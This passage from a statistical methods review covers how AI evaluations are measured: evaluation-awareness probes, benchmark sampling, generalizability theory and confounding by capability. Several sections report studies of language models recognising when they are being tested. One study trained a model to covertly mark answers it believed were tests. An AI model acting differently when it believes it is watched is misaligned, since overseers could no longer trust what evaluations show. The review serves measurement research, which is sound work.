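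The benchmark-format groups differ in authorship as well as context. The test questions are the original benchmark items, while the deployment questions are ShareGPT messages that DeepSeek-V3 rewrote. Authorship can have a sizable effect on how test-like a text seems. For *EvalDetectBench*, researchers had six models each judge deployment transcripts from all six, which separates the writing model's effect from the judging model's. The writing model accounted for 11.25% of the variance in how test-like the transcripts seemed, a share that should have been close to zero if the transcripts had differed only by chance. Every judge found the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like.

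The retrained probe also had an easier test, because its test prompts came from the same groups as its training prompts. Devbunova trained it on 80% of the pooled prompts from all four groups and tested it on the remaining 20%. The standard probe was tested on two groups of prompts that were absent from its training data. The fall in errors from 94.5% to 7.2% therefore shows that the activations contain enough information to separate these particular groups, but not that the probe would recognise a test from a new source.

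Devbunova tested the probes on new sources, and neither probe labelled any of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench or the 400 in HarmBench as "evaluation", although both datasets are test sets. This may be because Llama 3.1 8B does not treat such requests as tests, since real users send harmful requests too. Even so, a probe that labels every MuTual line "evaluation" but no HarmBench request is hard to describe as a general detector of evaluation. Nayan and colleagues' probes, which were not trained on Devbunova's sources, were also far less accurate on the same prompts, though they used different models and a different way of choosing the weights.

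Nayan and colleagues also asked models directly whether Devbunova's prompts came from evaluation or deployment. The best AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 on Needham and colleagues' conversations to 0.491 on Devbunova's prompts. Several models called nearly all the benchmark-format prompts tests, whatever their origin, so they were evidently relying on format. The low scores are weaker evidence that the models lack awareness, because most people would also mistake a MuTual line for ordinary conversation.

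Nayan and colleagues also trained a probe on the standard set of prompts and tested it on altered versions. Its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, while the model's own accuracy at the task fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. They infer that the model has an internal representation of evaluation that doesn't depend on format. However, the alterations added instructions before or after the prompt and left the original wording in place, so a probe that had learned the wording of the two sources could have scored equally well.

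Devbunova's negative result is about probes trained in the standard way, so it holds regardless of what the retrained probe learned. It covers only linear probes on one model with 8 billion parameters. Devbunova claims that these probes fail to isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

### What a cleaner design would need

Each source should supply both test and deployment prompts, in both formats, which gives four groups. Researchers could have one model rewrite all the prompts, so that every group contains machine-written text, and match prompt lengths across the groups. They could also use several sources and test the probe only on sources excluded from its training data.

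Even that design would label prompts by their source, which may differ from what the model infers. An MMLU question rewritten as a casual request may be what a student would type, giving a model no reason to think it was a test. Conversely, a model might reasonably take a ShareGPT message with four lettered options for a test question. The standard probe would then misclassify the prompt's source while correctly classifying what the model had inferred. Format may be one of the main ways models recognise tests, and removing its influence completely would remove some real awareness.

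To separate context from a prompt's format, length and source, a researcher can attach a randomly chosen statement about the context to each prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) partly did this. It built its probes from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one version tells the model it is talking to a real user and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for all six models. But the test set compared real users' messages with items from the honesty benchmark MASK, so context was again confounded with source. Within MASK alone, the probe's scores had almost no correlation with how much models mentioned being tested, although such mentions were rare.

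Donnelly and colleagues created a label for each prompt by training Qwen3.5 27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and to avoid discussing this in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU questions, but in only 0.1% when the system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation. On HarmBench, the rate rose from 5.0% to 94.3% when the system prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation. The questions and their format stayed the same, so format alone can't explain these changes.

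They then tested whether probes built on the original model could predict the symbol within a single dataset, which holds the source fixed. The best of ten probes had an AUROC of 0.79 on real users' messages but was close to chance (0.51 and 0.53) on two sets of prompts designed to study evaluation awareness. A probe built from pairs that state the context, like those of Heidari and colleagues, scored 0.48, 0.49 and 0.44 on the same three sets. This probe reached 0.93 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, but those prompts began with "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97.

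The symbol is an imperfect label too. In the final stage of training, the model was trained on benchmark prompts with the symbol and ordinary conversations without it, which may have strengthened any link between the symbol and prompt format. The model also responded mainly to prompts that looked like exam questions, and much less to signs that a harmful request was a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained only one such model, so their near-chance results might not hold for others.

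## Test items and prompts that are not a random sample

Crossing context with format, as Devbunova did, separates the two variables for the prompts in the study. Whether the result holds for other prompts depends on where the study's prompts came from. The same is true of stratification and regression, since each holds a third variable fixed within one collection of items. Researchers usually express the uncertainty from the choice of items as a standard error, which assumes that the items are a random sample, but few evaluations meet that assumption.

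### What a standard error assumes

The assumption is explicit in the work of Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He supposes that a test's *n* questions are independent random draws from an unseen and infinitely large "super-population" of questions. The quantity of interest is the model's average score over that whole population. If every answer is right or wrong and the average score on the test is *s*, the standard error is

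$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

A model that gets 65.5% on 5,000 questions has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64.2% to 66.8%.

This uncertainty arises because a model may answer the same question differently on different attempts, and because another draw would have contained different questions. The second source matters only to a reader who wants to generalise beyond these 5,000 questions. If a model always gives the same answers, the standard error of its 65.5% score is 0 for a reader who cares only about these questions and 0.7 points for one who wants to generalise.

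Miller also shows that the standard error can be too small when related questions are treated as separate draws. MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German. Treating the 2,500 questions as separate draws gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while treating each problem as one draw gave 1.62. For DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, treating each passage as one draw tripled the standard error.

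The paper introducing *evalci* (2026), a software library for simple precision checks, re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant. But these checks measure only the uncertainty that comes from drawing questions at random, so they don't help if the questions were chosen some other way.

### Convenience samples and items that earlier models failed

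Benchmarks rarely sample their items at random. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some items, and 7.0% used only random sampling. They report in their results that 12.3% relied entirely on convenience samples, meaning items that were easy to obtain, and another 27.0% used them in part. However, their recommendations give 27.0% as the overall figure.

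One example is AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers, which are harder for language models. Asking a thousand more AIME questions would shrink the standard error without fixing this problem.

Other benchmarks select items by a rule, and one tempting rule is to keep the items that existing models get wrong. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to tell them apart. Discarding everything an earlier model can already answer spreads the scores out again, but it also selects on a collider:

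```
difficult inference  →  earlier model fails, so item is kept  ←  misleading wording
```

Take an invented pool of 1,000 questions. Of these, 400 require a difficult inference and 200 have misleading wording. The two features are unrelated, so 80 questions have both. The earlier model fails every question with either feature and answers the other 480 correctly, which leaves 520 questions for the new benchmark. Now test a new model that can make all the inferences but always falls for misleading wording:

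| Questions | Correct in the full pool | Correct in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult inference | 320 of 400 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Easy inference | 480 of 600 (80%) | 0 of 120 (0%) |

In the full pool, difficulty does not affect this model's performance. In the benchmark, the model appears to solve difficult questions and fail easy ones, because the only easy questions left are those with misleading wording. Stratifying the benchmark by difficulty would show this false pattern, and adjusting for difficulty could not remove it.

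Selecting questions that a model failed also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a pool of questions correctly, each gives the same answer whenever a question is repeated, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a benchmark made up of the questions the first model got wrong, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 80%. A newer model that tends to fail the same questions as the first, perhaps because it comes from the same developer, would score lower on this benchmark than an equally good model from another developer.

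### Reweighting the strata

If the researcher knows how the items differ from the population, stratification can correct for an unrepresentative mix. The score for a population is the average of the rates in each stratum, weighted by the stratum's share *W* of the population:

$$\text{score} = \sum_h W_h\, p_h$$

Suppose model A gets 90% of easy items and 40% of hard ones, while model B gets 80% and 60%:

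| Model | Easy items | Hard items | 80% easy, 20% hard | 30% easy, 70% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 80% | 55% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 76% | 66% |

Model A is better on the first mix and model B on the second. They tie when two thirds of the items are easy. The first two columns come from the test results, but we can't tell from those results which mix is right. A hospital could find out by classifying a random sample of the questions its doctors ask. Nobody can do this for "mathematical reasoning", because no list of all the relevant problems exists, so there the separate rates are more informative than any average of them.

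Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. If the test has 800 easy items and 200 hard ones, model A's standard error is 1.1 points on the 80/20 mix but 2.4 points on the 30/70 mix, because the estimate now depends mostly on the 200 hard items. If the test has no items from a stratum, the model's score on that stratum is unknown. When that stratum makes up a fifth of users' questions, the overall score could lie anywhere within a range of 20 points, however many other items the test has.

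The method also assumes that the test items in each stratum resemble the population's items in that stratum. Competition problems and doctors' questions can both be labeled "hard" for different reasons, so sharing that label doesn't make one a substitute for the other.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists had the same problem in experiments with words. Suppose a region of the brain responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". This doesn't show that the region responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs in general, because the difference could come from these particular words. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, use this example to explain an error that the psychologist Herbert Clark named the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973.

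A statistical analysis treats a variable as a fixed effect if the levels in the study are the only ones of interest, and as a random effect if they are a sample from a larger population. Psychologists routinely treated participants as random and words as fixed. The resulting p-values account for the possibility that other people would respond differently, but not for the possibility that other words would produce different responses, so they apply only to the words tested.

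With *n* participants and *m* words, the variance of an average response is roughly

$$\frac{P}{n} + \frac{S}{m} + \frac{E}{nm}$$

where *P* is the variance between participants, *S* the variance between words and *E* the remaining noise. Recruiting more participants shrinks the first and last terms but leaves *S*/*m* as it was. The fallacy is to leave that term out.

Westfall and colleagues simulated experiments in which the stimuli varied strongly, then compared the usual analysis, which ignores this variation, with one that allows for it. Allowing for it reduced the standardised effect on average by 41% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 81% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. They also picked 100 brain-imaging experiments at random from the literature and found that 63 had used several stimuli in a setting that clearly called for generalising beyond them.

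Clark's remedy was a test that treats both participants and words as random. The researcher calculates one test statistic, *F*₁, after averaging over words and another, *F*₂, after averaging over participants, and combines them:

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1F_2}{F_1+F_2}$$

If both statistics are 6, the combined value is 3. In a large two-condition experiment, the threshold for significance is about 4, so the result would pass each separate test but fail the combined one.

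In simulations reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found that the separate tests can, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended. The combined test, by contrast, misses too many real effects when items vary little. A more basic objection is that experimenters seldom choose words at random. Schuurman (2011) summarises a reply to Clark by Raaijmakers and colleagues, who point out that experimenters often match the words in the two conditions. Matching removes much of the variation that Clark's test allows for, so the ordinary test may be good enough.

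AI evaluations usually give every model the same questions, which is a strong form of matching. A question that is equally hard for all the models lowers all their scores and leaves the differences unchanged. Matching can't remove interactions, where a question or the way it is asked suits one model better than another.

### Dividing the variance among models, prompts and items

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, estimates how large such interactions are. It treats every choice that the researcher could have made differently, such as the wording of a prompt, as a "facet" of the measurement. If several models *m* each answer several items *i* under several prompt wordings *w*, the variance of the scores divides into seven parts:

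$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_w + \sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_{mw} + \sigma^2_{mi} + \sigma^2_{wi} + \sigma^2_{\text{res}}$$

The first three parts are the average differences between models, between wordings and between items. The next three are interactions. For example, σ²ₘᵥᵥ would be large if one wording put model A ahead and another put model B ahead. The last part contains the three-way interaction and noise.

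The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in models' average scores that reflects stable differences between the models. With *k* wordings and *n* items, it is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mw}/k + \sigma^2_{mi}/n + \sigma^2_{\text{res}}/(kn)}$$

The average effects of wordings and items shift all the models' scores by the same amount, so they don't affect the models' ranking. They count as error if the aim is to report a model's level, and the coefficient for that purpose is lower.

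Suppose the variance is 4 for models, 6 for the interaction of model and wording, 2 for the interaction of model and item, and 4 for the residual:

| Wordings | Items | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.83 |

With a single wording, no number of items can raise the coefficient above 0.40.

The same theory can test whether a trend is stable. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) applied it to more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. They estimated the average gain in score from model size and how much that gain varied across benchmarks, architectures, contributors and types of tuning. The reliability of the gain was 0.53 for raw scores, meaning its variance was almost as large as the square of its average. The reliability rose to 0.97 when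 they replaced raw scores with a general factor estimated from the individual answers. The trend with model size can therefore be unstable for one score and very stable for another from the same leaderboard.

### Thirty-six pairs of wordings

Noël applied generalizability theory to evaluation-awareness probes. A probe built from the difference in average activations requires prompts that suggest a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use, but the method doesn't specify how to word them.

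Noël wrote six descriptions of an evaluation and six of ordinary deployment. In one evaluation description, an oversight team is watching the session live. In one deployment description, the model is an agent halfway through a user's job. The same tasks followed every description, and each of the 36 pairings of an evaluation description with a deployment description gave one probe.

Each probe then scored the standard set of 400 test and deployment prompts that Nguyen and colleagues had used. The published studies measure how far the AUROC is from 0.5, the value for guessing, in either direction at the model's best layer, so a value of 0.2 means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3. These are the values for four Qwen2.5 models when the evaluation description stays the same and only the deployment description changes:

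| Deployment description | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent halfway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service behind an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who wrote the first description would report that larger models are more aware of being tested, while one who wrote the third would report the opposite. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

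Correlations across four models vary widely by chance, so the range alone is weak evidence. Noël therefore split the 400 prompts in half at random 20 times and estimated each pair's slope against model size on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the smaller number of prompts. The slopes therefore depend much more on the wording than on the choice of test prompts.

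This check can't rule out quirks of the four models, because the same four appear in both halves. If the 3B model responds strongly to one description for reasons unrelated to its size, that description's slope will still reproduce on any set of prompts. That would still be an interaction between model and wording, and would undermine a scaling claim based on one wording.

Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The generalizability coefficient for one wording and one sample of items was 0.018, where 0.80 is a conventional target. It would rise only to 0.021 with unlimited items, but to 0.541 with unlimited wordings and the items as they were in the study. By the formula above, a limit of 0.021 means that the interaction between model and wording had about 47 times the variance of the models.

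The probes themselves show the same dependence. Two probes built from the same pair of descriptions but different tasks pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical directions. Probes built from different pairs of descriptions had an average similarity of 0.37.

Noël also scored the probes in 12 ways that all fitted the published method, varying details that published descriptions leave out, such as which layers to include and how to encode line breaks. The choice among these 12 ways accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component.

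### Test labels that surface words give away

The words alone predict the labels almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993) in the 400 standard prompts that the probes have to classify. This is because the test prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions, with words like "choice" and "would", while the deployment prompts are real requests, with words like "write" and "message". A probe could do well just by responding to this vocabulary, and more wordings would not fix that.

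Noël therefore tested probes trained with the "evaluation" and "deployment" labels randomly swapped within the training pairs. This removes any consistent information about evaluation but leaves everything else unchanged. The probes still scored between 70% and 116% of the published values for the four Qwen2.5 models, partly because the statistic takes the best layer and counts a deviation from 0.5 in either direction as success.

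Only one of the four published values was at least two standard deviations above the meaningless probes when the prompts used one chat layout. Two values met that threshold with another layout, but neither was for the model that met it with the first. The released code contains both layouts and doesn't record which one produced the published numbers.

### The published scaling claims

Two studies had used these scores to investigate whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that the score follows a power law in model size and proposed using it to forecast deceptive behaviour in future models. They left out the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, and cited reports that benchmark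 data had contaminated that family's training.

Excluding models partly because of their results also selects on the outcome, and here it removed a clear counterexample. Noël found that the smaller Qwen2.5 models outscored the larger ones with half of the 36 pairs of wordings. The pattern could come from either the wording or contamination, so observing it with one wording can't show which.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more model sizes within each family, including Qwen. In Gemma 2, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered at larger sizes. Manek concluded that no simple power law fits these families. In both, the probe worked best at a layer near the end of the network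 in small models, but at a much earlier layer in the largest ones.

The scaling result of Chaudhary and colleagues held up after the one correction that Noël could apply. Subtracting the score that comes from picking the best of many layers lowered the correlation with model size from +0.600 to +0.561. Comparing the models with meaningless probes would be a stricter test, but it would require running all 15 models again. Even if the models were independent, a correlation of 0.561 across 15 of them would have a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.83, which is compatible with a real trend but much too imprecise for forecasting.

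Manek's claim about depth held up less well. When Noël resampled the test prompts, the best layer moved across 26% of the network for the median model and up to 83% for the least stable one, because many layers scored almost equally well. Noël concluded that the data can't establish a shift in depth. That may be slightly harsh, since Manek reports the best layer moving from 97% of the way through the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 2% in the 14-billion one, far more than the 26% for the median model. But nobody has shown that the best layer's position is stable in those two models.

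Noël attributes the disagreement about the direction of scaling to wording. I doubt that this explains the difference between Chaudhary and colleagues' study and Manek's, because the two probably used the same wording. Chaudhary and colleagues built their probes from 203 question pairs that Nguyen and colleagues had written, and Manek followed the same method with a set of 203 pairs. The models are a more likely reason, since one study tested Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 and the other tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. Noël acknowledges that the two slopes can't be compared directly because of this. He also found that two of the released score files may have their rows and columns swapped, and that the sign of the published relationship depends on how one reads them.

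Despite these doubts, Heidari and colleagues cite Chaudhary and colleagues' result as a reason to think that evaluation awareness is unlikely to decline.

### Four models and a designed set of wordings

The coefficient of 0.018 comes from four models in one family, which is very few for estimating how much models differ. Noël repeated the design on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models:

| Family | Models | Range of correlations with size | Share of variance from the model | Coefficient |
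|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.99 to +0.94 | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.62 to +1.00 | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.84 to +1.00 | 13.1% | 0.263 |

The Qwen2.5 coefficient is 0.012 here instead of 0.018 because Noël recalculated it to match the other two. In every family the correlation could take either sign, and the interaction between model and wording was larger than the average difference between models. But the coefficients differ by a factor of more than 20, and 83% of the OLMo-2 correlations were positive, so a single wording is much less misleading for OLMo-2 than for Qwen2.5.

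Noël designed the wordings rather than sampling them from a population, a weakness they share with the test items in most benchmarks. The variance shares therefore describe only these 36 pairs, and more similar descriptions would have produced a smaller wording effect. Noël replies that the correlations in both published studies fall within the range found across the 36 pairs. This is weak reassurance, because a range from −0.99 to +0.94 contains almost every possible correlation.

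The choice of models matters just as much. In a separate analysis of seven models from three families, the coefficient for comparing families with a single wording was 0.00002. Adding three SmolLM2 models raised it to 0.640, which would look respectable in a published paper. Noël warns against using that figure because all three added models have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the analysis can't distinguish differences between families from differences in size.

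## Confounders that are unmeasured or measured with error

A random sample of items helps a result generalise, but it doesn't correct for an omitted confounder. Stratification and regression hold fixed only the variables a researcher has measured, and only as well as they were measured. Statisticians call what remains residual confounding. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues dealt with an unmeasured confounder by fine-tuning every model on the same task data. Most researchers have only a table of scores, so they have to judge how much a missing or badly measured variable could have changed the result.

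### Omitted-variable bias

Suppose the right regression for a safety score is

criterion = *a* + *b* × score + *c* × capability + error

but a researcher leaves out capability. The coefficient on the score will then be

$$b_{\text{short}} = b + c\,d$$

Here *d* is the coefficient from regressing capability on the score, so it measures how much more capable models tend to be for each extra point. The bias is *c* × *d*, the omitted variable's link with the criterion multiplied by its link with the score. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, call these links the confounder's "impact" and "imbalance". Statisticians credit the formula to a 1938 paper by William Cochran, according to *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022).

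In the earlier worked example, the safety score correlated 0.60 with the criterion, and capability correlated 0.80 with the score and 0.75 with the criterion. With all variables measured in standard deviations, *b* is 0, *c* is 0.75 and *d* is 0.80. Leaving out capability gives the safety score a coefficient of 0 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, all of it bias. The bias can also hide a real effect. If more capable models had lower safety scores but did better on the criterion, *c* × *d* would be negative and would cancel some or all of a positive *b*.

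A researcher without capability data sees only the 0.60. It could be a real effect of 0.60 with no bias, no effect with a bias of 0.60, or an effect of 0.90 with a bias of −0.30. For each of these, we can invent a third variable with the necessary correlations without changing any observed score, so all three fit the data equally well. Testing more models would only give a more precise estimate of the sum of the effect and the bias.

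People often add whatever covariates they have and check whether the coefficient moves, but this doesn't rule out unmeasured confounders. For example, a coefficient that barely changes after adjusting for answer length could still fall to zero after adjusting for capability. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that there is no inherent reason to assume that bias from observed variables reveals the bias from unobserved ones. Adding every available variable isn't safe either, since some may be mediators or colliders.

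### A capability measure with reliability 0.7

Measuring a confounder badly is like omitting part of it. A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from the quantity it is supposed to measure, with the rest being error. Suppose the capability measure in the example has a reliability of 0.7 and its errors are random, unrelated to anything else in the analysis. Every correlation with true capability then shrinks by a factor of √0.7, or about 0.837:

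1. The correlation between the safety score and measured capability is 0.80 × 0.837 = 0.669.
2. The correlation between the criterion and measured capability is 0.75 × 0.837 = 0.627.
3. The correlation between the safety score and the criterion is still 0.60, because capability plays no part in calculating it.

The partial correlation becomes

$$\frac{0.60 - 0.669 \times 0.627}{\sqrt{(1-0.669^2)(1-0.627^2)}} = \frac{0.18}{0.578} \approx 0.31$$

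With a perfect measure of capability, the partial correlation was 0. With the noisy measure, the adjustment removed only 0.42 of the 0.60 correlation that capability had produced, or 70%, and left 0.18 in the numerator. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the safety score measures something beyond capability. Random error in the safety score itself would not have this effect, because it would shrink the 0.60 and 0.80 correlations by the same factor and the numerator would stay at zero.

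A reliability of 0.7 is realistic for a single benchmark. Epoch AI's median correlation between benchmarks from different categories was 0.68. If two benchmarks measure the same capability equally well and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between them equals the reliability of each. Averaging *k* such benchmarks raises the reliability to *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the correlation between them. This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With *r* at 0.68, the false association in the example shrinks as follows:

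| Benchmarks in the capability score | Reliability | Partial correlation (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

A score built from many benchmarks is therefore a much better control than a composite of two, such as MMLU and GPQA. But these figures are optimistic because benchmarks often have correlated errors, such as the systematic shifts that Jo and Wilson describe. If all twelve benchmarks are multiple choice, skill at multiple choice raises the correlations between them and inflates the estimated reliability, so the combined score can have almost no random error and still measure the confounder poorly.

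Related errors can also make an adjustment remove too much. If the safety test is also multiple choice, adjusting for a multiple-choice capability score removes skill at the format along with capability. The partial correlation could then be too low.

Random error in the capability measure matters little when capability is only weakly related to the criterion. In Wang and colleagues' audit of agent-safety benchmarks, the knowledge composite correlated only 0.08 with jailbreak safety. Even if the composite's reliability were only 0.5, the true correlation would be about 0.11, far too small to explain AgentHarm's adjusted correlation of 0.72. The composite could still miss another kind of competence that affects both tests.

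### False positives in larger samples

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) investigated how often this problem produces false discoveries in claims of "incremental validity", which are claims that a measure predicts an outcome over and above some other construct.

Westfall and Yarkoni's first example uses simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise on hot days. Over 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 repeated simulations, a spurious association remained after controlling for the ratings.

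They then calculated false-positive rates for other situations where the confounder explains the whole association. The test should give a false positive 5% of the time. In this table, the second column is the confounder's correlation with both the predictor and the outcome, and the predictor and the confounder have the same reliability:

| Sample size | Correlation | False positives, reliability 0.4 | False positives, reliability 0.8 |
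|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The rate rises down the table even though the confounding gets weaker, because a larger sample makes the test more sensitive to any association, including the one that a faulty adjustment leaves behind. In the capability example, the false partial correlation of 0.31 would be statistically significant about a quarter of the time with 18 independent models, about 60% of the time with 50, and nearly 90% of the time with 100. Larger model panels reduce the noise that made Wang and colleagues' results so uncertain, but they make this error more likely.

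Westfall and Yarkoni found that the false-positive rate usually peaks when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7. It falls at lower reliabilities because the predictor's reliability drops along with the confounder's, until all the correlations are too weak to detect. If only the confounder is badly measured, the false association keeps growing as the confounder's reliability falls.

Reporting estimates instead of significance tests doesn't help. In one of their cases, the true partial correlation was 0.01, both measures had a reliability of 0.4, and the confounding was strong. With samples of 100, the average estimate was 0.22, and 95% of estimates fell between 0.02 and 0.40, a range that excludes the true value.

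Two noisy measures of the same construct will each predict an outcome while controlling for the other, because each contains some information about the construct that the other lacks due to error. Inferring from this pattern that the measures capture different constructs can therefore be a mistake. Westfall and Yarkoni put the false-positive rate for this inference above 65% with reliabilities of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and a sample of 300. A regression in which a safety score and a capability score both predict good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that they measure two different things.

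### What a general capability score measures

These calculations treat capability as a single quantity with a true value. Kearns tested whether benchmark results support that idea, using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 tasks from BBH. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Model size alone predicted 47% of the variation in this factor, and Kearns concluded that the factor was a stand-in for size.

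Ren and colleagues' capability score is a principal component, which has a further weakness in Kearns's view. Principal component analysis has no separate term for measurement error, so the quirks of individual benchmarks end up in the capability estimate. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" keeps size, capability and error apart:

$$F = w \log n + u, \qquad B' = LF + E$$

- *n* is the model's number of parameters.
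- *F* is a list of its capabilities, and *w* is how strongly each depends on size.
- *u* is the part of each capability that size does not predict.
- *B′* is the model's task scores, after a transformation that allows for guessing and for the way scores level off near 100%.
- *L* is how much each task depends on each capability.
- *E* is the error specific to each task.

With this model, the dominant factor disappeared. The three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The largest was most important for simple tasks such as counting objects, the second for tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third for tasks such as keeping track of several steps.

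However, Kearns also fitted the transformed scores without size, and the three largest factors then accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation had therefore broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference, so this comparison doesn't show that the dominant factor was just size. Kearns checked this more directly by subtracting the part of each task score that size predicts. This lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement between tasks but leaves much of it unexplained.

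Kearns also left out each task in turn, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used those estimates to predict the missing scores. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model's advantage over principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. Its advantage over size was more consistent, appearing on all 19 tasks. Benchmark results evidently contain a lot of information about a model that its size doesn't, so adjusting for parameter count can't replace adjusting for capability.

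Developers rarely publish the sizes of leading models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead. The August 2026 study took scores from a public leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. Four of its twelve benchmarks were "economic", meaning they stand in for paid professional work or multi-step tool use. The main analysis covered the 96 model configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis and tested in two ways whether the economic benchmarks measure something distinct.

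In the structural test, Zhu looked for a separate economic factor by removing the part of each benchmark's scores that release date predicts, then counting how many factors were larger than random data would produce. Only one factor was that large, so there was no distinct economic factor.

The predictive test hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted it from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores, while three factors explained 80.8%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. By this test, one general index omits information that helps predict economic scores.

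The predictive result is weak evidence for a distinct economic capability, because using three factors improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks by even more, 0.048 on average. The eleven predictors also included the other three economic benchmarks, and the advantage reversed when Zhu used tree-based methods instead of linear ones. Even the linear result could reflect more accurate measurement of the same general capability, because a regression on three factors can weight the benchmarks better than a simple average, which weights them equally.

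The structural test has the opposite weakness. With only 96 configurations, a second factor must be large to stand out from random data, so the test could easily miss a small but real economic capability. Zhu attributes the disagreement partly to these different standards and recommends that researchers who claim validity state which test they relied on.

When models were released over several years, a general capability score used as a control variable is partly a measure of how new they are. Release date predicted about half of the variation in Zhu's largest factor. Adjusting for date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the interval for this drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points. Adjusting for date also removes real progress, since newer models have better data and training. Comparing models released at about the same time avoids the need to model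 the effect of date.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Since no measure of capability is perfect, some statisticians calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn the result. This is called sensitivity analysis. Cinelli and Hazlett describe the confounder by two numbers: the share of the remaining variance in the score that it explains, and the share of the remaining variance in the criterion. "Remaining" means after the adjustments already made, which for the criterion include the score itself. Their robustness value is the level that both shares must reach to reduce the estimated effect to zero. If *r* is the partial correlation, then

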